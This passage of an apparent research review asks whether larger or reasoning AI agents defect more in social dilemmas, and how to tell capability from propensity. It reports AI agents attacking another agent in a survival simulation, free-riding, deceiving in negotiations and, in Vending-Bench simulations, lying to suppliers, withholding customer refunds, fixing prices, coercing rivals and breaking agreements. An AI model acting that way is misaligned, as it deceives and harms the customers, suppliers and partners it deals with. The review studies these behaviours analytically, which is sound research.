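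Because the researchers wrote this rule, the agent's behaviour provides no evidence about its propensity to defect. But the same setup would work well with a learned rule. Every agent would have the same two trained policies, and the experimenter would vary only the size of the network that chooses between them. All the agents would then be equally skilled at carrying out an attack, though those with smaller networks might still be worse at recognising a good moment to attack.

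An experiment may need more than two policies. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to train several in advance, each on a different weighted sum of the players' rewards. A policy learns to help another player when that player's reward has a weight of 1, and to ignore that player when the weight is 0. A policy trained to ignore a rival doesn't necessarily attack it, so the experimenter would still have to check what each policy does.

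An agent that has spent a million steps attacking might also continue out of habit, because it has had little experience of anything else. To test for this, the designers can start some agents with a cooperative policy and others with a defecting one, then see whether they end up behaving the same way. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) did this with pairs of agents, and all four combinations of starting policies ended in full cooperation. Those agents used a method designed to detect cooperation and respond to it, so ordinary learners might stay closer to their starting policies.

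### Copying a large network's policy

Another control trains a small network to imitate a large one. In *Policy Distillation*, by Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), a large network learned to play an Atari game by trial and error. The researchers recorded its inputs and the value it assigned to each possible action, then trained a smaller network to reproduce the relative values. Across ten games, small networks with about a fifteenth of the parameters matched the large networks' scores on average. The smallest, with 62,000 parameters, reached 84 per cent of those scores.

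Small networks that learn the games directly do considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suspect that a large network helps an agent learn quickly from rare successes, even though the finished policy doesn't need all that capacity. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) likewise reports that larger networks generally learned faster and performed better.

This would help answer the open question of whether small networks attack less in Gathering because they can't represent a good attack or because they rarely discover one. If a small copy of an aggressive large network attacks as well as the original, small networks can represent the policy, and discovery is the more likely obstacle. The outcome isn't obvious, because the default Gathering network had roughly half as many weights as the smallest Atari student.

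Training the small network to copy the large one doesn't measure the small network's propensity, because it copies the large network's choices along with its skill. The experimenter would then have to let the small network keep learning from the game's rewards. If it keeps attacking, the earlier difference was probably in what small networks had managed to learn. If it stops, it may be losing the skill, or attacking may bring it less reward. Testing how accurately it aims before and after the extra training would help show which.

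### Matching agents on skill

It may be simpler to compare agents that already hit equally often when instructed or set up to attack. For instance, a large network partway through training might match a small one at the end of training. The two would still differ in experience, and the small one might be unusually good for its size.

Chance can make agents of different skill look well matched. Suppose small agents have a true hit rate of 40 per cent, and a researcher tests each with 20 shots. Some will hit 12 or more by luck. If the researcher pairs those with large agents whose true hit rate is 60 per cent, the small ones will hit only about 40 per cent of the time in the main experiment and seem less aggressive. Retesting skill after pairing would reveal the problem.

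Matching models on general ability or size leaves even more possible explanations for a difference in cheating. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, and they completed similar shares of Thaman's tasks, 77.8 and 81.2 per cent. Yet V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The developers had used much more reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, though other parts of the later training also differed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, therefore warns against attributing differences in cheating between models to scale.

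Switching reasoning on or off within one model avoids that problem. But reasoning can help an agent notice an option, judge its value and carry it out, and it can also change what the agent decides. This comparison therefore needs the same checks on skill and comprehension as a comparison between models of different sizes.

### One-action attacks between language models

No published study seems to have varied both agent size and the difficulty of attack together in a social dilemma. None seems to have used skill-first training, copying or matching to explain why larger agents defect more. The closest experiments have only an easy attack, so they fill only one column of the two-by-two table.

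In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents side by side in a simulated world with no food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy and lost some every turn. It could move, stay, share energy, or use a single action to kill the other and take its energy. The prompt gave no goal. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models, including GPT-4o-mini, never attacked.

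Masumori and Ikegami say that aggression emerged only in larger models, but their results don't show a clear effect of size. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and neither did the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two Gemini models attacked equally often. Judging from the figures, each model also had only six trials, and a model that attacks 30 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of making no attacks in six trials.

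Skill at carrying out the attack can't explain why GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4o-mini didn't, because the attack took one action. A difference in comprehension might explain it, since GPT-4o-mini neither attacked nor shared under the standard prompt and so may not have understood what either action would achieve. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 16.7 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o-mini shared in half of them.

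Researchers could easily add a hard version, in which the agent might have to follow a moving target for several turns and enter its exact position before attacking. Running both versions with several sizes of one openly available model family would minimize differences in training. Each model should also play both versions under a direct order to attack, and should answer questions about the consequences of an attack.

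## Larger and reasoning models in simple games

A language model can defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma just by naming an option, so models hardly differ in their ability to carry out the defection. If one model defects more than another, the likely reasons are differences in how well they understand the game, what objectives they pursue, and how inclined they are to defect.

### Adding reasoning to a one-shot game

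*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested GPT-4o in a one-shot, four-player public goods game, with and without written reasoning. Each player could keep 100 points or put them into a project that doubled them and split the result equally among the four, so a contributor got back 50 of its own 100 points. The prompt set no goal, stating only that the model was taking part in a game and that everything else, including good strategies and future interaction, was uncertain.

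When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it first had to write out five or six steps of reasoning, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 trials. Random answers would have produced about 50 contributions, so the extra steps did more than make its answers random.

In another version, GPT-4o gave its answer and was then told to reflect on it and answer again, which cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent. This is weaker evidence because nearly all the first answers were probably cooperative, so changed answers could hardly do anything but lower the rate. A request to reconsider may also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

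Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them up so that the partner received 200. Each player therefore ended with 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both defected, while a lone defector ended with 300 and its partner with none. They also ran a dictator game, in which the model had 100 points, its partner had none, and the model alone decided how many to give away.

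| Model | Cooperates, Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributes, public goods | Share given, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 96% | 93% | 32% |

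Every reasoning version cooperated less than its counterpart, but the size of the drop varied widely. Across the three games combined, it was smallest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the researchers only switched reasoning on. In each of the other pairs, the two models are separate releases. Li and Shirado assume that both share the same foundations, but their later training differed.

The Gemini pair may also reflect a preference for the first option. Option A was always the cooperative choice in these two games, and always the choice to punish in two further games about responding to bad behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose option A in 396 of its 400 trials across the four games. Affonso randomised the labels and their order, and found that the same model cooperated no more than 18.5 per cent of the time in any round. This concern doesn't apply to GPT-4o, because it chose option A in only 13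 of 100 trials in one of the punishment games.

Those punishment games also help to separate free-riding from aggression. A model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had cheated it or robbed someone else. An agent that wanted to get ahead of its rivals would punish often, since the other player would lose far more than it did. But o1 punished less often than GPT-4o in both games (4% versus 13% of the time in one, and 59% versus 98% in the other). So o1 withheld help but showed no particular inclination to do harm. The results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed.

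Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups. All-o1 groups contributed about 20 per cent of the time and ended up much poorer than all-GPT-4o groups, which nearly always contributed. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on them. It also began to cooperate more, while GPT-4o began to cooperate less, so each model's cooperation rate depended on the group it was in.

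### Public goods with punishment and reward

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion in a longer game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between two groups, one of which let its members reward and punish each other, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions grew by 60 per cent and were shared equally among its members. Members of the group that allowed rewards and punishments had another 20 tokens to spend on these, and each token either added one to another member's payoff or removed three. Each agent could end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

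The four conventional models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases, and no conventional model ever gave that few.

All the models, however, had to write out their reasoning before each decision, and the prompt for choosing a group told them to reason deeply about the best strategy. The comparison is therefore between models with different training, all of which reasoned to some extent. Within one model, more reasoning went with larger contributions:

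| o3-mini's reasoning setting | Average contribution | Gave 15 tokens or more | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |

At high reasoning effort, o3-mini mostly gave either a lot or very little, whereas at low effort it usually gave about half. The high-effort result comes from a single run in which the seven agents influenced one another, so the upward trend in giving could be due to chance. It is still some evidence against a simple rule that more reasoning leads to more free-riding.

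Affonso's data include two closer comparisons, again without an assigned goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with thinking and 39.8 per cent without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, and its thinking version 26.5 per cent. The gaps may be small because the ordinary versions could also write out some reasoning as they decided. The games were also mostly repeated, which gives a model that thinks ahead a reason to cooperate.

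### Parameter count has no fixed direction

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open models, including several sizes from the same families. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs Affonso used. In a public goods game, four copies had 20 points each per round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four. The Qwen3 models ran with their optional reasoning mode switched off. The table shows the results for two of the families, with contributions as a share of the 20 points.

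| Model | Cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Whether larger models defected more depended on the game and the model family. In the public goods game, larger Qwen3 models free-rode more, but larger Qwen2.5 models free-rode less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, larger Qwen3 models defected less, and only the smallest always defected.

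The 32B model's behaviour makes some sense for a selfish player that thinks ahead, because free-riders are harder to punish in a group than in a pair. No steady preference easily explains why the 4B model betrays a single partner every time but gives a group everything it has.

These are small models, and each family has only two or four sizes to compare, even though each figure comes from 30 runs. Four of the 12 models ran in compressed form, so size may not be the only difference between them. Changing the generation could matter almost as much as changing the size. For example, Qwen1.5 7B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in all of them.

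Among commercial models, Affonso found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation did. The study covered 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, about 30 percentage points more than its small Haiku models. Affonso reads this as a sign that cooperation grows with capability, but only the smaller models also played other language models, which weakens this comparison as it does the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini.

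A forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a tournament of more than 100 models and about 10,000 games, in which smaller models defected more than larger ones in the same series. That averages roughly two games per pair of models, though each model played a couple of hundred in all. The players could also talk to each other, so differences in skill may again account for some of the difference in defection. GLM-4.5 finished in the top 15 while cooperating a great deal, often by persuading its opponent to settle for a draw. If larger models are more persuasive, they may defect less because persuasion works better for them than defection.

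The same model can also behave very differently from one study to the next. Llama 3.3 70B gave 94 per cent of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how the length of the remembered history affects cooperation, it cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when it answered without reasoning. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 22 per cent after its opponent had defected. Differences in prompts, payoffs and opponents can evidently outweigh any effect of size, so comparisons are useful mainly within a single study.

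Even small layout changes can shift how often a model cooperates, in ways that its preferences would not predict. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options and changed nothing else, Qwen3 14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40.

### Checking comprehension

Researchers can ask a model about the game before they interpret its choices. In *Nicer than Humans* (2025), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello systematically questioned three older models to check whether they understood the rules and could read the record of earlier rounds. The models then played 100 rounds against opponents that defected randomly at various rates. The models tended not to defect first, and they cooperated more often than they defected only when the opponent rarely defected.

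Another check changes the payoffs to test whether a model uses what it knows, which a quiz can't show. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* includes a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, so neither selfishness nor fear gives a reason to defect. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while three newer reasoning models cooperated every time. GPT-4o once explained that defecting was "likely safer" because both players had defected in the previous round.

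Mistakes at that rate would by themselves produce 40 per cent cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the same study's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though, better comprehension did not lead to more defection overall. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8 per cent of rounds and Claude 4.6 in 56.7, while GPT-4o cooperated in 42.9 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 54.4. The newer models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner, which always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, but 18 per cent of the time with an extortionate partner, which cooperated just often enough to give the other player a reason to cooperate while earning more itself. In theory, a player earns the most from an extortionate partner by always cooperating, so the low rate with that partner looks more like retaliation than an attempt to earn more points.

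The newer models also did better than the older ones in the harmony game when the researchers reduced how much the models could think. Their comprehension therefore seems to come partly from training, not only from reasoning during the game.

Bin Tareaf ran a similar check with a version of the repeated game in which cooperating always earned more points. Qwen3 32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is the textbook move in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it lost points, so the defection only looked strategic. The model had probably learned to defect last from descriptions of the ordinary game.

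Qwen3 8B's generous behaviour is equally hard to interpret. In an ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player received 40 points for rejecting an offer. Qwen3 8B still accepted every offer, even those of 10 points. Its full contributions to the public good may come from the same failure to respond to payoffs.

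### Overusing a shared resource

Poor comprehension can also make a small model look greedy. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource, such as a fishery, that regrows if they leave enough of it.

Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake fills up again, so they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month there isn't enough for everyone to take 12, so they take what is left. Taking a fifth too much has emptied the lake, and each agent has caught about 32 tonnes in total when it could have kept catching 10 every month.

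An agent that takes 12 tonnes may not care about the others, but even a purely selfish agent would want the lake to last if it could do this arithmetic. Only the most powerful models that Piatti and colleagues tested kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Without communication, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. The researchers' analysis, which included separate tests of the skills the task requires, suggested that the weaker models failed partly because they couldn't foresee the long-term effects of taking too much.

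The resource lasted four months longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This is consistent with a failure of foresight, because the agents may have missed that consequence without the prompt. But the prompt could also work as a moral appeal, so the result doesn't rule out a change in what the agents were willing to do.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reran GovSim with eight of its original models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and found that the same models passed and failed as in the original study. It also added the newer DeepSeek-V3, which managed the resource about as well as GPT-4-turbo. Yet DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 per cent of Li and Shirado's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Restraint benefits an agent in a fishery with many months to go but loses it points in a single round, so a model that understands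 both situations can cooperate in the first and defect in the second with the same preferences.

Affonso argues more broadly that comprehension can't explain why current models differ in how often they cooperate. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, while their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 in coordination games and from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth. Models with fairly similar strategic ability therefore treated their partners very differently. This is good evidence for real differences in propensity, but the strategic depth scores vary enough that comprehension may still differ somewhat, and skill at guessing numbers or dividing forces between battlefields may not carry over to a social dilemma.

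### Seeing that defection pays

The simplest explanation of Li and Shirado's results is that GPT-4o was always trying to get more points for itself, but needed to reason to work out that keeping its points would leave it with more. Some of the written justifications in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game fit this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous model, wrote that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each token it contributed would return only 0.23 tokens to it, so this was true only if the others rewarded it generously. When o1-mini free-rode, it correctly explained that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff.

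The dictator game is a problem for this explanation. A model needs almost no reasoning to see that it loses the points it gives away, yet all four reasoning versions gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts. Reasoning must have done something besides helping the models understand the payoffs.

The models weren't purely maximising their own points, since they would then have given nothing in the dictator game. On average, o1 gave away 42 per cent of its points in that game but cooperated in only 16 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, shared almost equally in the dictator game and hardly ever cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that wanted a fair result but expected its partner to defect would behave this way, because cooperating with a defector would leave it with nothing and its partner with 300 points. So some of the defection in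 these games may come from models expecting their partner to defect. Asking each model to predict its partner's choice would help show how much.

Reasoning may also lead a model to adopt an objective that nobody gave it. Li and Shirado describe one trial in which GPT-4o broke the decision into five steps, starting with clarifying the objective and ending with considering uncertainty and the instruction to "ensure self-interest". The prompt hadn't mentioned self-interest. GPT-4o may have inferred that someone playing a game for points is supposed to collect as many as possible. If so, its understanding of the task changed, and one sentence in the prompt might reverse that change.

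Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also didn't state a goal in their prompts, but the prompts weren't entirely neutral. Each agent saw its total payoff so far, and the sample history they printed also included the agent's rank. Andreoni found that people contributed about half as much when they merely learned their rank. A reasoning model may be more likely to take such a detail as a hint about what counts as doing well.

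### Selfish, neutral and group objectives

Tewolde and colleagues removed this ambiguity by telling every model to maximise its own points. Their one-shot public goods game had three players instead of four, but a contributor again got back half of what it put in, so their GPT-4o results can be compared with Li and Shirado's.

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Contributes |
|---|---|
| No objective, direct answer | 96% |
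| No objective, 15 steps of reasoning | 33% |
| Maximise own points, reasoning before answering | About 20% |

Most of the fall occurred when the model used reasoning, before it was told to be selfish. The two studies worded their prompts differently, so the remaining fall is only a rough estimate of the instruction's effect.

Bin Tareaf's study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma varied the reasoning instruction and the persona separately. Qwen3 8B always cooperated under the standard prompt. An instruction to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points, and a self-interested persona without that instruction cut it to zero. Two copies that defect throughout each earn 1 point a round, when they could have earned 3 by cooperating, so reasoning didn't help Qwen3 8B find a more profitable way to play. The model may have treated the ten-round game as if it were a single round.

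Tewolde and colleagues observed near-universal defection among recent models, which is best understood as obedience to that instruction. None of the written justifications mentioned trust or the welfare of the group, except for a few from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on. Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning, which makes sense if the instruction had already set the objective and the game was easy enough to understand without reasoning.

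If this interpretation is right, the same models should cooperate once cooperating gives them a higher payoff. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by adding several mechanisms to the games, including contracts and mediators. The models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them.

A contract commits players to payments that depend on what they do. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points. Each player then ends up with 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. If it cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does, delegating never leaves a player worse off than defecting.

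On a scale where 0 per cent is the payoff from universal defection and 100 per cent is the payoff from universal cooperation, average payoffs rose from 7 per cent in the plain games to 70 per cent with mediators and 80 per cent with contracts. Letting players see a new partner's record raised payoffs to only 23 to 32 per cent, depending on how much of the record they saw. The models' most common justifications for their choices under these arrangements were their own payoff and strategic equilibrium. Models with a general inclination to defect would have had less reason to accept terms that made defection unprofitable.

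GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated in the plain games, did worst under both arrangements, at 24 per cent with mediators and 45 per cent with contracts. It sometimes recognised which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its cooperation in the plain games was therefore partly a failure to carry out its instructions, and a developer who mistook it for a disposition to cooperate would see less of it in a later version that played better.

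Defection can still do harm when the model is only following instructions. A company may well tell a purchasing agent to get the best deal for the company, and a model that obeys will exploit partners that have no protection. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the instruction causes the defection, the company can change the instruction or insist on enforceable contracts, whereas changing the instruction may achieve little if the model would defect anyway.

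There is little evidence on how models behave when given a group objective. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so at scale. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, o3 withheld information even though its instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue, which is hard to explain as obedience. However, agents lost nothing by sharing, so the game wasn't a social dilemma.

A more informative experiment would run one model with reasoning on and off under three conditions, in which it is told to maximize its own points, told to maximize the group's points, or given no objective. If reasoning lowered contributions under the selfish objective and raised them under the group one, it would be helping the model pursue whatever goal it had. If reasoning lowered contributions even when the model was told to maximize the group's points, and the model correctly identified which choice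 earned the group more, that would be much better evidence that reasoning makes a model more inclined to defect.

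## Negotiation and simulated business

Cheating in a negotiation takes more skill than choosing an option from a list. An agent may have to keep up a bluff over several messages, make a believable threat, or agree to terms it plans to break. A more capable agent should be better at all of these, but also at honest bargaining, so how good a deal it gets is not evidence of whether it cheated.

### Pretending to want a hat

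Software negotiators feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them well before today's language models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner by chatting in English. Each side had private point values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate conversations between people. Some then practised with the points they won as their reward. Some also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message.

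Lewis and colleagues found that an agent sometimes asked for an item worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if making a concession. Suppose an agent values a ball at 8 points and a hat at 0, and its partner would like both. If the agent admits it only wants the ball, it has nothing to trade, but if it first insists on the hat, it can offer to give up the hat in return for the ball.

The agents were rewarded only for points, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that they had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. But the paper gives examples of this behaviour, not a rate, and some of the people in the training conversations may have deceived in the same way. The scores are even weaker evidence of deceit. Agents with both reward training and planning averaged 8.3 points against purely imitative agents, which averaged 4.2, but planning also helps an agent choose honest offers.

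### Measuring the deal and measuring the deception

Studies of newer language models tend to measure either how good the deal was or how honest the negotiator was. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), models bought and sold consumer goods for clients, and some got much better deals than others. The costly mistakes included spending over budget and accepting unreasonable offers. These are failures of competence, so a client with a weak agent can lose money even when the seller is honest.

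An agent can also get good results without being harsh. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents did better on all the main measures, although dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured deception directly in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Models with seemingly harmless objectives were deceptive in about 26 per cent of their conversational turns, which is a measure of propensity. Instructing models to deceive raised deceptiveness by at most 31 per cent relative to the baseline, a result closer to a measure of capability. Further training against deception cut it by more than three-quarters, so the models' capabilities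 alone did not determine the original rate.

None of these studies follows the same negotiators for long enough to see whether they keep their promises. The best evidence on that comes from simulated businesses.

### A year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives each model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test covers stock, pricing, fees and negotiation with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The headline score is the average over five runs. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a technology news site.

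In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. In the prompt, each agent is told to maximise its profits relative to its competitors' and warned that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down after a year. This makes the assigned objective competitive as well as selfish. With a single rival, an agent would gain as much by reducing the rival's profits by $100 as by earning $100 itself.

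### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, it had the best results on the single-player test. Futurism gives its average as just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that, in the simulation, it colluded on prices, took advantage of a player in a desperate situation, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

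After promising a customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund, Opus 4.6 wrote that "every dollar counts", decided to pay her anyway, and then changed its mind again. Ignoring her saved simulated time as well as the $3.50, because sending emails and payments used up time. In another case, it told a competitor that it was already coordinating with someone else on prices of $2.50 for standard snacks and drinks and $3.00 for water, and invited the competitor to charge similar prices.

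Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.7 behaved in much the same way. It invented quotes from other suppliers to get better prices and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested for faulty items. In the single-player test, it finished with $10,937 at its highest reasoning effort setting.

An earlier version of Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations, showed the clearest aggression in the series when it played the Arena against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment for which the supplier hadn't billed it. The other two models did neither. Anthropic did not give Andon Labs the final version to test, but expected it to behave at least modestly better because it had scored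 somewhat higher for prosocial behaviour in other tests.

Opus 4.8 reversed the trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kinds. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent after agreeing to collude. It also frequently threatened price wars against agents that undercut the agreed price. It was a much worse trader, and lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

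Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had lower prices, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices, but it came last, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

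Opus 5 combined misconduct with high earnings. It had the highest single-player average, $11,182. TechFeed reports that in an Arena round in July 2026, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200). It also made false claims to suppliers, ignored complaints about refunds, and used wholesale supplies to put pressure on rivals' prices. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model can deceive rarely across many kinds of conversation but often in a competition for survival.

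### Sorting misconduct by the skill it takes

The kinds of misconduct in these simulations differ greatly in difficulty.

| Conduct | What it takes | Models that did it | Tested, with no report of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a refund owed to a customer | Doing nothing | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 5 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Lying to a supplier | One false sentence | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Opus 5 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
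| Fixing prices | A proposal or a reply, and a willing partner | All the Claude models in this table, and GPT-5.5 in some runs | None |
| Making a rival dependent on one's supplies | Surplus stock, a good wholesale price, a rival that needs it, and a believable threat | Mythos Preview (earlier version), Opus 5; Fable 5 planned it | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |

A model that can run a business for a simulated year can also write a false statement. If models differ in how often they commit such easy kinds of misconduct, the difference must therefore come from how often they notice the option or choose it, as in a matrix game.

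Greater capability raises an agent's success rate more for a scheme with several steps than for a one-step lie. Suppose that making a rival dependent takes five steps. An agent that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will complete the scheme in 8 per cent of its attempts (0.6⁵), and one that gets each right 90 per cent of the time will complete it in 59 per cent. The better agent would succeed more than seven times as often, even if it were no more inclined to try. For a one-step lie, the same improvement would raise the success rate by only half.

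If a new model commits more of the easy kinds of misconduct, it is probably more inclined to misbehave, whereas an increase only in the hard kinds may just mean that it is better at them.

By this test, Mythos Preview's treatment of its wholesale customer could reflect capability. Opus 4.6 was willing to exploit a desperate competitor but may have lacked the stock or foresight to control one. Keeping the duplicate shipment looks more like propensity, because staying quiet about a supplier's mistake takes no skill. But the system card doesn't say whether a supplier ever sent the other two models a duplicate shipment, so they may not have had the chance to keep one.

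The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is easier to interpret. Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, so it had not lost the ability to invent a quote or withhold a refund. It stopped doing both, which points to a lower propensity. Fable 5 then went back to lying to suppliers, though it was more capable still.

An agent may not think of defecting, however, even when defecting would be easy. To withhold refunds, it has to notice that the simulation may not punish it, and Opus 4.6 weighed the risk of bad reviews before it decided not to refund Bonnie. A weaker agent might pay every refund because it never considers the alternative. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to read the model's reasoning or ask it what happens to sellers who don't pay.

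### Cartels and broken agreements

Price-fixing is hard to place in the ranking because, as with the pricing algorithms, an agent defects by undercutting its partners. If an evaluator counts both the cartel and its collapse as misconduct, an agent that joins a cartel will score badly whether it keeps to the agreed price or undercuts it.

TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Comparing their reliability also requires knowing how many agreements each model made, since an agent that breaks 11 of 50 agreements is more reliable than one that breaks both of its two. Breaking a price agreement takes no skill, since the agent only has to lower a price, so a broken agreement would suggest propensity. But an agent may also forget what it promised over thousands of messages, which would be a failure of memory. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum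 price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Whether this was deception or forgetting depends on what the model had in its notes at the time.

A cartel also requires at least two agents. In the five runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude and GPT-5.5 never did. But Andon Labs had earlier seen GPT-5.5 take part in cartels, and called this the only slightly worrying thing about its behaviour. So GPT-5.5's record on price-fixing depends on which other agents are in the market, or on chance.

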